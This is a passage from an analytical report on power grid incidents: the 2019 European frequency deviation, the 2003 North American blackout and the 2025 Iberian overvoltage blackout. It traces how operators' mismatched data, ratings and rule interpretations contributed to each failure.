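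The task force made five recommendations, three of them about hourly deviations. Eurelectric (2019), which represents the electricity industry, objected that the frozen measurement was the actual cause, that the hourly deviation was an aggravating factor, and that there were few proposals for preventing another frozen measurement. It also feared that generators would have to pay for the wrong remedy. The *17th Market European Stakeholder Committee (MESC) Draft Minutes* (ENTSO-E, 2019) record ENTSO-E's reply that the two problems had come on top of each other.

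Both organisations had something at stake, since limits on how fast power stations may change their output would cost generators money, and the faulty data were an operator's responsibility. The numbers support ENTSO-E's account of the minutes around 21:02. Its task force calculated that hourly deviations should stay within 75 mHz to leave room for the loss of two large power stations, and this one was about twice that. Eurelectric had the better case on the remedies, because hourly deviations were a familiar daily problem and the undetected error was new. The task force recommended fail-safe standards and ways to detect frozen values, but it gave hardly any detail.

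### What operators changed

*Long Lasting Frequency Deviations* gave the detail two years later. Much of it collects good practice from different companies, some of which were still adapting their systems when ENTSO-E published it. The table lists the main checks on measurements and relates each to the fault of January 2019. The right-hand column is inferred from the published account of that fault.

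| Check | Would it have exposed the fault? |
|---|---|
| "First" and "second" values come from different sources over different paths | Yes, if an alarm also compared them |
| Alarm when the two values differ | No, because both were copies of one reading |
| Alarm when a value has not changed for about a minute | Yes, within minutes |
| Comparison with the state estimator's result | Yes, because the estimator had the correct flows |
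| Quality code attached to each value | Only if the equipment marked the value as old |
| Flows into and out of a substation must add up to zero | Only if some of the readings were still live |
| Both operators' values for a border must match | Yes, if TenneT supplied the controller's value |

Some of these checks work only in combination. An alarm for differences is useless if both values come from one instrument, and a second path achieves little if nobody compares the results. The alarm for unchanged values deals most directly with the original problem. Flows on a large grid hardly ever stay constant, so operators can treat a value that stays unchanged for a long time as a fault rather than a steady flow. This alarm will be false whenever a flow really is steady, so it needs a sensible threshold.

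The sum-to-zero check can detect a mixture of old and new readings, but it misses the fault if every reading from a substation freezes at the same moment. The old values still add up to zero because they were all correct when they froze. Comparing two operators' values for the same border avoids this problem, provided that each operator takes its own measurements. ENTSO-E planned to automate that comparison in the operators' shared monitoring system in 2021.

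Operators also added an alarm that does not depend on finding the faulty instrument. It sounds when grid time drifts by more than 6 seconds within 4 hours, equivalent to an average frequency deviation of about 21 mHz. Amprion and Swissgrid calculate the drift by different methods so that one can check the other. If they agree that the deviation is real, they work through a checklist, and if that fails, they ask every operator to work through another checklist.

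The new alarm would have helped in January 2019, though perhaps not much. Between the failure of the link and 10:00 the next morning, the clocks lost 29 seconds, an average of 5.6 seconds in 4 hours, which is just below the alarm's threshold. Because the error grew as the wind dropped, the alarm would probably have sounded before 10:00, when Amprion noticed the problem without it, and almost certainly by early afternoon. With a K of 27,000 MW/Hz, a constant error of less than about 560 MW would not set off the alarm. Such an error would eventually trigger only the older 60-second limit, unless operators corrected the clocks first.

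### Whether long-lasting deviations became rarer

ENTSO-E wrote in 2021 that it was "convinced" the measures would make long-lasting deviations smaller and less frequent. European rules set a target of at most 15,000 minutes a year in which the frequency is more than 50 mHz from 50 Hz. ENTSO-E's annual reports give the number of these minutes but do not count long-lasting deviations.

ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report for Year 2019* (2020) found that frequency quality in 2019 was within the required levels. The annual total was 9,000 to 11,000 minutes between 2020 and 2022. It exceeded the target in 2023, which ENTSO-E's *2023 Annual Load-Frequency Control Report* (2024) attributed to long-lasting deviations, mostly above 50 Hz. The total was 14,670 minutes in 2024 and 13,922 in 2025, according to ENTSO-E's *Load Frequency Control Annual Report 2025* (2026). Both figures are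 lower than in 2023 but still well above those for 2020 to 2022.

The 2023 deviations had a different cause from the 2019 one. Bulgaria and France contributed most. Bulgaria's operator had more power than it could absorb, partly because an accident had put a large pumped-storage plant out of service. In France, a strike had disrupted the supply of reserves. Both operators lacked the means to correct an imbalance, and better data would not have provided them. In a letter that ACER (2022), the EU's energy regulation agency, quotes, national regulators had already called long-lasting deviations the main problem and attributed them to a lack of the reserves that bring the frequency back to 50 Hz. ENTSO-E's *System Operation European Stakeholder Committee* (2023) shows that by June 2023 operators were examining why reserves had underperformed in the largest of these events.

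The French operator, RTE (2025), also counted more significant events linked to frequency deviations, with 19 in 2023 and 16 in 2024, up from an average of about 4 a year from 2017 to 2022. It connects the increase with shortages of automatic reserves and ever larger changes in cross-border schedules.

Hourly frequency deviations have also persisted, even though European markets moved to 15-minute trading on 1 October 2025. ENTSO-E's *35rd System Operation European Stakeholder Committee (SO ESC) Minutes* (2025) report a dip of 117 mHz on 1 December. A representative of power plant operators had seen no change since the switch, while ENTSO-E thought the season had been better than earlier months of the year.

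This evidence does not show whether frozen measurements have become rarer. Operators' explanations for missing their targets between 2022 and 2025 concern reserves, market rules, war damage and delays in joining a common balancing platform, and none mentions a frozen measurement. But operators have to give these explanations only when their area's control error is outside its limits, and in January 2019 the faulty controller made TenneT's control error look normal. The count of minutes with frequency deviations above 50 mHz could also miss a frozen measurement, because a 30 mHz shift lasting two days would add to the count only if another deviation pushed the total past 50 mHz.

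## Neighbours with different pictures of the same grid: the August 2003 blackout

At 15:35 on 14 August 2003, none of the four control rooms with data on northern Ohio's high-voltage grid had a correct list of the lines in service. Half an hour later the grid there began to collapse, and within minutes the failure spread to eight American states and two Canadian provinces. About 50 million people lost power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force put the cost in the United States at $4 billion to $10 billion.

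FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran the grid to its south. FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator was MISO, which oversaw 37 control areas between Manitoba and Kentucky. AEP's was PJM, so the boundary between the two coordinators ran through Ohio.

At 13:31 the Eastlake 5 power station on Lake Erie shut down, and Cleveland had to import more power. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and disconnected: Harding-Chamberlin, then Hanna-Juniper, then Star-South Canton. Their power moved to one remaining large line, Sammis-Star, and to smaller lines, more than a dozen of which then failed. A relay disconnected Sammis-Star at 16:05:57. NERC, the industry body that wrote the operating rules, reported in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that the cascade would have been difficult or impossible to stop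 after that.

The grid had met the N-1 criterion until the first line opened at 15:05. From then on, one more loss would have overloaded other lines. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the rules to correct this, but its operators didn't know the line was out.

### An outage missing from MISO's model

MISO was supposed to notice such a condition even if FirstEnergy missed it. Its state estimator normally ran every five minutes and supplied data to the program that simulates outages. Neither worked properly for most of the afternoon, and the problem began outside Ohio.

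At about 12:15 the estimator returned a result with too large an error. A line in Indiana had gone out of service, but MISO had not yet set up the link that would pass the line's status to the estimator automatically. An analyst corrected the status by hand and had a good result by 13:00. He had switched off the five-minute timer while looking for the fault, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

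At 14:02 contact with a tree took Stuart-Atlanta, a Dayton Power and Light line in southern Ohio, out of service. MISO did not monitor the line because it came under PJM. Around 14:40 MISO's staff noticed that the estimator was not running and restarted the timer. The estimator failed again because its model still had Stuart-Atlanta in service. At 15:09 an engineer named that line as the likely problem, but a MISO operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to get a solution with the line in the model. Just after 15:30 MISO called PJM, learned that the line was out and corrected the model. The estimator worked at 15:34 and the outage simulation at 15:41, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third line.

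The earlier example of two parallel lines shows how one wrong status can do this. An estimator typically minimises the sum of the squared differences between the measurements and its own values. Suppose the first line has opened, so its meter reads 0 MW and the second line's meter reads 1,200, but the model has both in service. In the model the first line has to carry three times as much as the second. If the second carries *f*, the estimator has to minimise

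(3*f* − 0)² + (*f* − 1,200)²

and the best it can do is *f* = 120. It reports 360 MW on a line that is carrying nothing and 120 MW on a line that is carrying 1,200. Both meters are right, and the result is far from both. On a real grid the program solves nonlinear equations by repeated approximation, and with a wrong status it may never settle on an answer.

Losing the Stuart-Atlanta line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid. In the Task Force's simulations, flows and voltages around Cleveland were the same with the line in or out of service. The line mattered only because MISO calculated the whole region in one model, so an error in southern Ohio also left it without results for Cleveland.

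MISO had looked for the outage in the System Data Exchange, a shared database where operators recorded outages, and found no entry for Stuart-Atlanta. But the database was not updated in real time, and NERC points out that Dayton had 24 hours to make an entry. A missing entry could mean that the line was in service or that Dayton had not yet reported the outage. MISO treated the database as up to date, a semantic mismatch about freshness much like the one in 2019, when a dead link looked like a steady flow. This mismatch may also be why the operator gave the engineer the wrong answer.

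A second MISO tool, which monitored selected groups of lines, used data from the same database. After the Harding-Chamberlin line opened, the tool kept calculating as if it were still in service. NERC found that with correct data, the tool could have shown by 15:10 that losing the Hanna-Juniper line, which failed 22 minutes later, would overload another line.

MISO also received live signals from FirstEnergy's equipment. When the Harding-Chamberlin line opened, MISO's screens showed that some circuit breakers had changed status, but an operator would have had to look up which line they belonged to. Nobody did, and MISO didn't learn that the line had opened until that evening. Standard formats for exchanging grid models record which breakers belong to which line, though MISO would still have had to build that information into its alarms.

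The Task Force is not entirely consistent about how little MISO could see. In one place it reports that MISO's outage simulation listed several hundred violations at about 15:00, some in FirstEnergy's area, but its main account is that the simulation had no valid input at that time. The wrong model may have produced many of the violations, and a list that long would have been hard to act on anyway.

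### Three calls to FirstEnergy

FirstEnergy's alarm software failed shortly after 14:14. It stalled while processing one alarm and produced no more, and the company had no system for detecting such a failure. The rest of the control system kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to AEP and MISO. Operators could have looked up the state of any line, but only by searching through many separate displays, and they had no wall map of the whole grid. They took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed. They did not become suspicious for more than 90 minutes, although NERC would have expected scores of routine alarms in that time on a typical day.

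The computer support staff knew about part of the problem. Two servers failed, at 14:41 and 14:54, and automatically paged them. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server and checked that all its programs were running. The alarm program was running but still stalled. The support staff considered the restart successful because the programs were running, and they never asked the operators whether alarms were arriving.

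Meanwhile, other companies were phoning the control room. The table lists three of their calls and the information each side had. Loadings are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which include both ordinary and reactive power.

| Call | What the caller had | What FirstEnergy's operators had |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32, AEP: Star-South Canton opened and reclosed at 14:27 | An alarm from AEP's end of the line | No alarm from their own end |
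| 15:36, MISO: losing Hanna-Juniper would overload Star-Juniper | An overload alarm, and a model that still included Harding-Chamberlin | No alarm for Hanna-Juniper or Harding-Chamberlin, both already out |
| 15:56, PJM: Star-South Canton is out and Sammis-Star is over its emergency limit | A calculated overload, based on a limit of 1,076 MVA | Screens that were probably slow to update, and a limit of 1,310 MVA |

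AEP called about Star-South Canton again at 15:19, this time with confirmation from a relay. The FirstEnergy operator answered that there had been no alarms and therefore no problem. This confident answer made AEP's staff doubt their own fault record, which was correct, and a minute later they decided to treat it as a "fluke".

Both companies knew that they disagreed about the line, but neither knew that a lack of alarms was no longer evidence that nothing was wrong. If AEP had asked when the last alarm had arrived, it would have learned that there had been none for more than an hour, and someone would probably have checked the software.

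In the second call, MISO warned FirstEnergy about what would happen if the Hanna-Juniper line failed, but the line had already failed four minutes earlier. FirstEnergy later said it discovered the loss of Harding-Chamberlin while following up on this call. The Task Force found nothing in the logs or recordings to support that.

In transcripts of a later conversation quoted by Associated Press (2003), a FirstEnergy technician told MISO, "We have no clue," and added that the company didn't know the status of some of the equipment around it. The MISO technician complained that he had called ten minutes earlier and thought FirstEnergy was working out what had happened, so MISO had been waiting for a diagnosis from a company that was poorly placed to make one.

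Another report named the wrong line. A tree-trimming crew had seen the contact that opened Hanna-Juniper, but at 15:45 it reported a fault on Eastlake-Juniper, which ran nearby. The operator's screen correctly showed power flowing on Eastlake-Juniper, so the crew's report looked false even though it had seen a real fault.

By 15:45 FirstEnergy's shift supervisor was telling a manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but after PJM called at 15:56 an operator concluded that "AEP must have lost some major stuff." The company never declared an emergency. Its operators worked on opposite sides of a hallway, kept separate handwritten logs, and rarely told one another what callers had said.

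AEP and PJM had better information but still chose the wrong remedy. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to cut 350 MW of electricity trades to relieve the Star-South Canton line. Most such cuts were for 25 to 50 MW, so staff tried to confirm why AEP needed so much. Neither company knew that Hanna-Juniper had opened three minutes earlier. Star-South Canton failed while they were still discussing the request. The cut would hardly have helped, because most of the power on the line was going to FirstEnergy's own customers.

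### Different ratings for Sammis-Star

The Task Force reports in a note that the companies also had different ratings for Sammis-Star, the line whose loss started the wider cascade. FirstEnergy rated it at 1,310 MVA for both normal and emergency use, while MISO, PJM and AEP used 950 MVA for normal conditions and 1,076 MVA for emergencies. At 1,200 MVA, FirstEnergy would have seen the line at 92% of its normal rating, and the other three would have seen it about 12% over its emergency rating. A line's owner supplies its rating, so the mismatch must have arisen somewhere between FirstEnergy and the others. The Task Force could not determine when or why the ratings had changed.

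This mismatch probably made little difference that day. The Task Force's simulations show Sammis-Star above its rating from 15:41, and they appear to use FirstEnergy's higher rating, since they treat the normal and emergency ratings as equal. If so, the line was overloaded by either company's rating when PJM called at 15:56. FirstEnergy's server failure better explains why it could not confirm the overload, since both servers were down again from 15:46 to 15:59.

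There is no sign of a disagreement over the Star-South Canton line, which AEP and FirstEnergy each owned in part. AEP reported that the line failed at 1,272 MVA, or 92% of its emergency rating of 1,383 MVA. The Task Force gives 93%.

Operators' ratings can also hide different assumptions about the weather. Wind cools a conductor and lets it carry more current without sagging too far. FirstEnergy assumed a wind of 6.3 feet per second when it calculated many of its emergency ratings. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Technology Corridor* suggests that AEP assumed 3 feet per second. In parts of the Akron area that afternoon, the actual wind was between 0 and 2 feet per second.

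These engineers think that overheated, sagging lines and poor clearance most likely combined to cause the faults. The Task Force blames the trees. Its case is strong for Harding-Chamberlin, which failed at 44% of its rating, too little to overheat the line even in still air. Star-South Canton failed at 93% of its rating with hardly any wind, so sag is harder to rule out there, although the trees had clearly grown too tall.

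### A voltage of 93%

FirstEnergy and its neighbours also set different minimum voltages. In normal operation, FirstEnergy allowed voltages as low as 90% of nominal and set its alarm at 92%. PJM, AEP and MISO all had a normal minimum of 95%, so a reading of 93% was acceptable to FirstEnergy but too low for them. AEP also used 90% on its 345-kilovolt grid, but only for conditions after an outage.

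Ohio Edison, one of FirstEnergy's predecessors, had set different minimum voltages for before an outage (95%) and after it (90%), as AEP did. FirstEnergy dropped the stricter limit in 1998 or 1999. By using 90% for both, it left no room for the fall in voltage that an outage causes.

To test the limit, the Task Force simulated how much reactive power it would take to hold a substation at various voltages. Normally, holding a lower voltage takes less reactive power. Below the critical voltage it takes more, so a shortage lowers the voltage, which makes the shortage worse until the voltage collapses. The critical voltage rises as equipment goes out of service. If the Perry nuclear plant had shut down after the Harding-Chamberlin line opened, the critical voltage at the Avon substation would have been 92.5%, and the voltage could have started to collapse before FirstEnergy's alarm sounded.

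Losing Perry, the largest generating unit in the area, was a realistic possibility. That afternoon its operator repeatedly called FirstEnergy about voltage swings and warned that the plant might shut down. A minimum voltage of 95% would have given more warning, but it would not always have been safe, because the critical voltage on a heavily loaded grid can rise above 95%. Setting a safe limit required studies of the particular area, which FirstEnergy had not done.

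The two inquiries disagree about how much this mattered. The Task Force lists FirstEnergy's voltage limits and poor planning among the causes of the blackout. NERC calls the voltage limits a deficiency because a voltage collapse did not start the blackout, and it reserves the word "cause" for conditions without which the blackout would not have happened. NERC's classification fits the first hour better, when trees were disconnecting the lines, but low voltage contributed at the end. Together with the high current, it made the relay on Sammis-Star register an overload as a short circuit.

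FirstEnergy disclosed its limits in its filings to the federal regulator for 1999 to 2003, and nobody challenged them. Neighbours who read the filings could have known that FirstEnergy meant something different by "normal" than they did.

### One rulebook, several readings

NERC's rules allowed this difference. They required companies to keep voltages within "normal limits" in ordinary conditions and within emergency limits otherwise, but each company set its own limits, so it could comply by lowering them. ECAR, the regional council that was supposed to review these limits, was made up of the companies themselves, and their representatives carried out its audits. The Task Force found that ECAR had consistently let members continue their past practices, and that NERC's "broadly worded and ambiguous standards" had allowed lax interpretations.

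The term "critical facility" caused a similar problem. The rules required companies to identify their critical facilities and to keep neighbours and coordinators informed of the status of those facilities. On 14 August four or five of FirstEnergy's capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, were out of service for inspection. FirstEnergy had never classified them as critical, so it told no one. MISO relied on FirstEnergy to say which facilities were critical, so the information it received depended on how FirstEnergy understood the term. NERC found that neither MISO nor ECAR had defined the term precisely enough to include the 345-kilovolt lines whose loss led to the cascade.

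The division of work was just as unclear. MISO left voltage monitoring to its members, and NERC concluded that coordinators and control areas had "adopted differing interpretations" of their responsibilities and authority. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, so it was uncertain how much authority MISO had over it, but the Task Force thought MISO should have given it orders anyway.

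Ambiguity in the standards excuses only part of what happened. The standards clearly required FirstEnergy to restore a secure state within 30 minutes and to warn its neighbours of an emergency, and NERC listed both failures among seven violations. The companies bound by the standards had also drafted and voted on them, so the industry had chosen the vague wording itself.

### How much the mismatched pictures explain

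FirstEnergy's chairman, H. Peter Burg, denied that one event on his company's lines had caused the blackout. In a letter that the Associated Press quoted, he pointed to "thousands of separate and discrete incidents" across a wide region. The Task Force tested this by building a model of the eastern grid and matching it to measurements at more than 1,500 points. In the model, the grid at 15:05 could have survived any one of over 800 failures. This is good evidence that conditions elsewhere in the Midwest did not make the collapse inevitable.

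The lines failed because of the trees. Three large lines would hardly ever fail by chance within 40 minutes in calm weather, and better communication would not have cleared the branches. FirstEnergy trimmed its trees on a five-year cycle, which was common in the industry, so its neighbours had reason to worry about their own lines too.

Nobody used the hour between the first line failure and the loss of Sammis-Star because the operators had mismatched pictures of the grid. NERC goes further and argues that every cause it lists, including MISO's outdated information, was necessary, so removing any one could have prevented the blackout. That is plausible for the trees but less certain for MISO, because an accurate warning at 15:10 would have reached operators who believed their grid was healthy and had already dismissed a correct report from AEP.

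Even if FirstEnergy's operators had believed the warning, they would have had few ways to act on it. After Eastlake 5 shut down, the Cleveland area had no generation in reserve, so the operators would have had to cut off customers. The Task Force's simulations suggest that cutting 500 to 1,000 MW of load before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis-Star line in service, even if the tree had still tripped the Star-South Canton line. Later, they would have needed to cut at least 1,500 MW. FirstEnergy had given them no way to disconnect that much load within minutes and no simulator training for emergencies.

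The software fault did more damage than any difference in ratings or limits, because it disabled the alarms that FirstEnergy's operators relied on most. It became a problem of interpretation only because the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was fine. If they had known about the fault, they could have checked the lines manually and would have had more reason to believe the people who called them.

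### The Southwest in 2011

Compliance with North American reliability standards became mandatory in June 2007 (Bhatt and Myrda, *10th Anniversary of Great Northeast Blackout*). On 8 September 2011, the loss of one 500-kilovolt line in Arizona led within 11 minutes to a blackout that affected about 2.7 million customers there and in southern California and Mexico. *Arizona-Southern California Outages on September 8, 2011* (2012), a joint report by the federal regulator FERC and NERC, found that some operators had planned the day with models of neighbouring grids that left out current outages and generation schedules. It also found that the model operators used to simulate outages in real time was inconsistent with the region's planning model, and that the two gave conflicting results. Making the standards mandatory had not eliminated such mismatches, though one event cannot show whether they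 had become rarer since 2003.

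## When many devices read the same voltage or frequency differently

The control rooms in Ohio in 2003 and Germany in 2006 had about half an hour or more to discover that they disagreed about a line, but automatic devices act too quickly for that. A wind farm, a solar inverter or a data centre's backup supply disconnects when the voltage or frequency it measures crosses a setting, often within a fraction of a second, which changes the voltage and frequency for every other device. In 2006, wind turbines that tripped at 49.5 Hz made a power shortage worse in this way. On 28 April 2025, a similar process, driven by voltage, blacked out all of mainland Spain and Portugal.

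### A model of the cascade

Suppose the power stations in a region absorb reactive power, which holds the voltage down. When one of them trips, the grid loses that absorption and the voltage rises for the rest. Let v₀ be the voltage with every station connected, a the rise that would follow if they all tripped, and F(v) the share of generation already tripped at voltage v. The voltage settles where

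v = v₀ + a × F(v)

How the voltage reaches that point depends on F′(v), the share of generation that trips for each further kilovolt. A 1 kV rise trips that share, which raises the voltage by another a × F′(v) kV and trips more stations. If a × F′(v) is below 1, each round of trips is smaller than the last and the process dies out. If it is above 1, each round is larger, and the voltage keeps climbing until few or no stations are left to trip.

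In a hypothetical region, the stations' thresholds are spread evenly from 430 to 440 kV, so each kilovolt trips another 10% of generation. The voltage starts at 432 kV.

| Round | Voltage if a = 5 kV | Share tripped | Voltage if a = 15 kV | Share tripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 432 | 20% | 432 | 20% |
| 1 | 433 | 30% | 435 | 50% |
| 2 | 433.5 | 35% | 439.5 | 95% |
| 3 | 433.75 | 37.5% | 446.25 | 100% |
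| End | 434 | 40% | 447 | 100% |

When *a* is 5 kV, the product is 0.5 and the region loses 40% of its generation. When *a* is 15 kV, the product is 1.5 and the region loses all of it, although the voltage started only 2 kV above the lowest threshold.

Now suppose every station has the same threshold, 440 kV. At 432 kV nothing trips, whichever value a has. But F jumps from 0 to 1 at 440 kV, so its slope there is infinite and the product exceeds 1 however small a is. Any disturbance that pushes the voltage to 440 kV trips everything at once. If a is 5 kV, the voltage drops back to 437 kV when the disturbance passes, but the stations are already off and do not return by themselves. (Similar AI agents that all react to an input in the same way may pose a related problem.)

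Which arrangement is safer depends on a. If a is small, spread settings give operators a warning, because a few stations trip before the others, but the region loses some generation at voltages where uniform settings would have kept it connected. If a is larger than the width of the spread, the warning is useless because the most sensitive stations set off the rest, and the region behaves as if it had a single threshold at 430 kV.

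Setting the lowest threshold high and spreading the thresholds widely avoids both problems. With thresholds from 440 to 460 kV and a at 15 kV, the product is 0.75. Nothing trips at 432 kV, and if v₀ rises to 442 kV the voltage settles at 448 kV with 40% tripped. The stations would need equipment that can withstand 460 kV. Operators can also reduce a by having the remaining stations absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises.

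The model leaves out trip delays and voltage differences between substations, both of which matter in the Spanish case. Many real relays wait before they trip, so they ignore short spikes.

### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate the blackout. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings, describes it as the first European blackout caused by overvoltage. The panel found no single root cause.

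Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the Iberian grid swung back and forth twice, for a few minutes each time. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish TSO, and its French counterpart damped the swings by cutting exports and putting lines back into service. These measures also raised the voltage, because a lightly loaded line produces more reactive power than it consumes. During the low-voltage part of the swings, Red Eléctrica's operators had also switched off shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power. They had to switch the reactors back on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

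Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant with a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 20 megavolt-amperes reactive (Mvar) at 100 MW and 10 Mvar at 50 MW. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, and their absorption fell with it. The net load on local grids rose by another 317 MW, partly because small rooftop solar systems had tripped. In the model's terms, v₀ was rising before any large plant disconnected.

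At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Plants in Badajoz supplying 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces about a second later. The feedback between lost generation and rising voltage was steep. According to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Granada plants had been supplying little more than 1% of Spain's demand, but they had also been absorbing 165 Mvar, and losing them raised the voltage at the nearest 400 kV substation from just under 418 kV to 424 kV.

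As generators disconnected, the frequency dropped, and frequency relays automatically cut off pumps and customers. But cutting demand also unloaded the lines and raised the voltage, which tripped more generators. The direct-current link to France, which was in constant-power mode to damp the earlier swings, kept exporting 1,000 MW throughout. The Spanish grid collapsed 27 seconds after the Granada trip, at 12:33:24.

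There were warning signs before the blackout. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren of Comillas Pontifical University recount that on 22 April, voltage swings tripped the overvoltage protection at ten railway substations and cut off an oil refinery in Cartagena. On the morning of the blackout, two railway transformers also tripped while the voltage on the transmission grid was within its limits. Red Eléctrica later called this a prelude to what could have happened elsewhere.

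### What 435 kV meant

Most of continental Europe keeps its 400 kV grids at or below 420 kV. Under a Spanish operating procedure from 1998, the normal range is 390 to 420 kV, but voltages of up to 435 kV may occur *eventualmente*, roughly "on occasion". Spain's regulator, the CNMC, points out in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas propuestas a raíz del incidente eléctrico* (2026) that nobody ever defined the word.

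Accounts of the blackout differ on whether the rules allow voltages up to 435 kV continuously or only occasionally. The panel's briefing says such voltages occur "on occasion", while Power Magazine refers to "transient conditions". *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, reports that CNMC told the panel it interpreted the rules as allowing continuous operation up to 435 kV. Red Eléctrica simply gives the operating limits as 375 to 435 kV.

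Power stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. The Portuguese operator, whose ceiling was 420 kV, would have treated a reading of 430 kV as an overvoltage, while Red Eléctrica would have accepted it. At that reading, an older Spanish plant would have been 5 kV below the point at which it could lawfully disconnect, and it would have had no margin if the grid reached the top of its permitted range.

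The problem was mostly a badly designed pair of rules, which anyone could have noticed by comparing them. Plant owners also misread the numbers. A rule that a plant must stay connected up to 435 kV sets a minimum. As Red Eléctrica put it, the rule does not require the plant to trip at 435.01 kV. A sensible owner would set the relay well above 435 kV and add a delay. Red Eléctrica found plants that had tripped below the required voltage or lacked a sufficient margin, which is typically more than 2%. The margin is needed to allow for measurement error. If a relay set to trip at 435 kV measures 2% too high, the plant disconnects at a true voltage of about 426 kV.

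The panel confirmed part of this. It found that some generators had protection settings below the required limits and that at least ten disconnections broke the requirements, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. The panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips, so it remains uncertain what share of them wrong settings caused.

*Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the voltage recorded at one of the Badajoz trips was 435.4 kV, just above the limit. But the instrument computes each value from a short stretch of the waveform, so the reading may already include the rise that the trip itself caused. Red Eléctrica used slower measurements and concluded that the voltage had been within limits before the trip. Whether the plant tripped too early could depend on a few hundredths of a second.

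The overvoltage that brought down the grid in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 didn't count as a voltage violation on Europe's official incident scale. According to a chapter of the final report reproduced in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, and the scale, which was designed for slower problems, requires more than 30. ENTSO-E recorded the event as a blackout instead.

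### Two sides of one transformer

Many Spanish solar and wind farms share private networks that collect their power at 220 kV and send it through a transformer to the 400 kV grid. The rules for staying connected apply where these networks meet the public grid, on the 400 kV side. But Digital Substation, a trade publication for protection engineers, describes units that tripped instantly because their relays measured an overvoltage elsewhere.

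The voltages on the two sides normally stay aligned because the transformer has a tap changer, a mechanical switch that adjusts its ratio. The switch works slowly, with a typical delay of 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, according to EPRI. On 28 April the voltage on the 400 kV side sometimes rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds.

In an invented example, a tap changer sets its ratio during the earlier swings, when the grid voltage is low, so that 390 kV on the public side gives 230 kV on the plant's side. The grid then recovers to 418 kV before the tap changer moves again. The voltage on the plant's side rises proportionally, to 246.5 kV, which is above the 245 kV that Spanish rules allow on a 220 kV grid. A relay on that side measures an overvoltage while Red Eléctrica's screens show a normal value, and both measurements are correct.

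Red Eléctrica inferred that something like this had happened near Granada, where the 220 kV side of the transformer tripped, and at the two Badajoz substations. EPRI considers it the most likely explanation for the first trip. Both conclusions rely partly on inference because many of the devices that tripped early had no high-resolution recordings.

In the terms used earlier for grid mismatches, the parties disagreed about the object, because they used "the voltage" to refer to two different places. CNMC found the same confusion in other rules. When each plant had a single owner and its own line, its busbar, connection point and metering boundary were in the same place. On shared networks they are in different places, and companies began to interpret the terms differently. One technical standard lets a plant on a shared line prove its reactive power capability at its own busbar, although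 the legal requirement applies at the connection point, which may be far away. CNMC's investigators sometimes had trouble finding out which company legally owned a shared network.

### The operator's account and the generators'

On the day the final report came out, the company said in a press release that "Red Eléctrica did not fail". Red Eléctrica (2026) counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, which it calls at least an "N-9", and argues that no operator has to withstand that many because the N-1 criterion covers far fewer. It also stresses that several conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. In simulations by panel members from outside Red Eléctrica, the blackout did not happen when those stations absorbed more.

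In the model, the nine trips are closer to a single event than to the nine separate accidents assumed in the "N-9" argument, because the plants responded to the same rising voltage and each trip raised it further. An N-1 check would not have revealed this unless it included the plants' actual trip settings and the voltage on their side of the transformer. The count of nine therefore shows that the usual check missed the danger, but it is weak evidence that nobody had a duty to foresee it.

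The power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review. EPRI says it does not judge fault, but the review supports much of the companies' case. EPRI describes a systemic problem with voltage control, with frequent overvoltage trips in previous years. It reports that fewer large generators able to control voltage were running that day than on any other recorded day of 2025. Red Eléctrica had planned for two such generators in the southwest. One became unavailable the night before, and Red Eléctrica did not schedule a replacement. EPRI also asks why nobody called on hydroelectric plants, which start quickly, when the gas plant Red Eléctrica requested needed an hour and a half to start.

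Red Eléctrica answers that the final report does not list its scheduling among the causes, and that every analysis had shown the system to be secure. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (2025) shows that those analyses assumed all generators would meet their voltage control obligations.

The obligations could be read in different ways. Red Eléctrica understood them as a duty to regulate voltage dynamically, moment by moment. The panel found that the rule didn't specify dynamic behaviour. It required a generator to match a reference value at least 75% of the time, with no economic penalty for missing it. EPRI explains that the rule applied to five-minute samples over each hour, so a station could ignore its reference for a quarter of an hour and still comply. Nuclear plants controlled the voltage at their own terminals automatically, but staff adjusted them by hand to follow the target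 on the 400 kV side. Anyone who counted on these stations for a fast response was relying on more than the rule required. Some stations missed even the 75% mark, though, and a difference of interpretation doesn't excuse that.

In a joint statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), renewable industry associations made a different complaint, that the law had not allowed renewables to take part in voltage control. This slightly overstates the restriction, since CNMC describes participation under a 2014 decree as voluntary, alongside the duty to hold a fixed power factor. But according to slides from EPRI (2025), Spain had required the capability for many years and had not used it, which supports the substance of the complaint.

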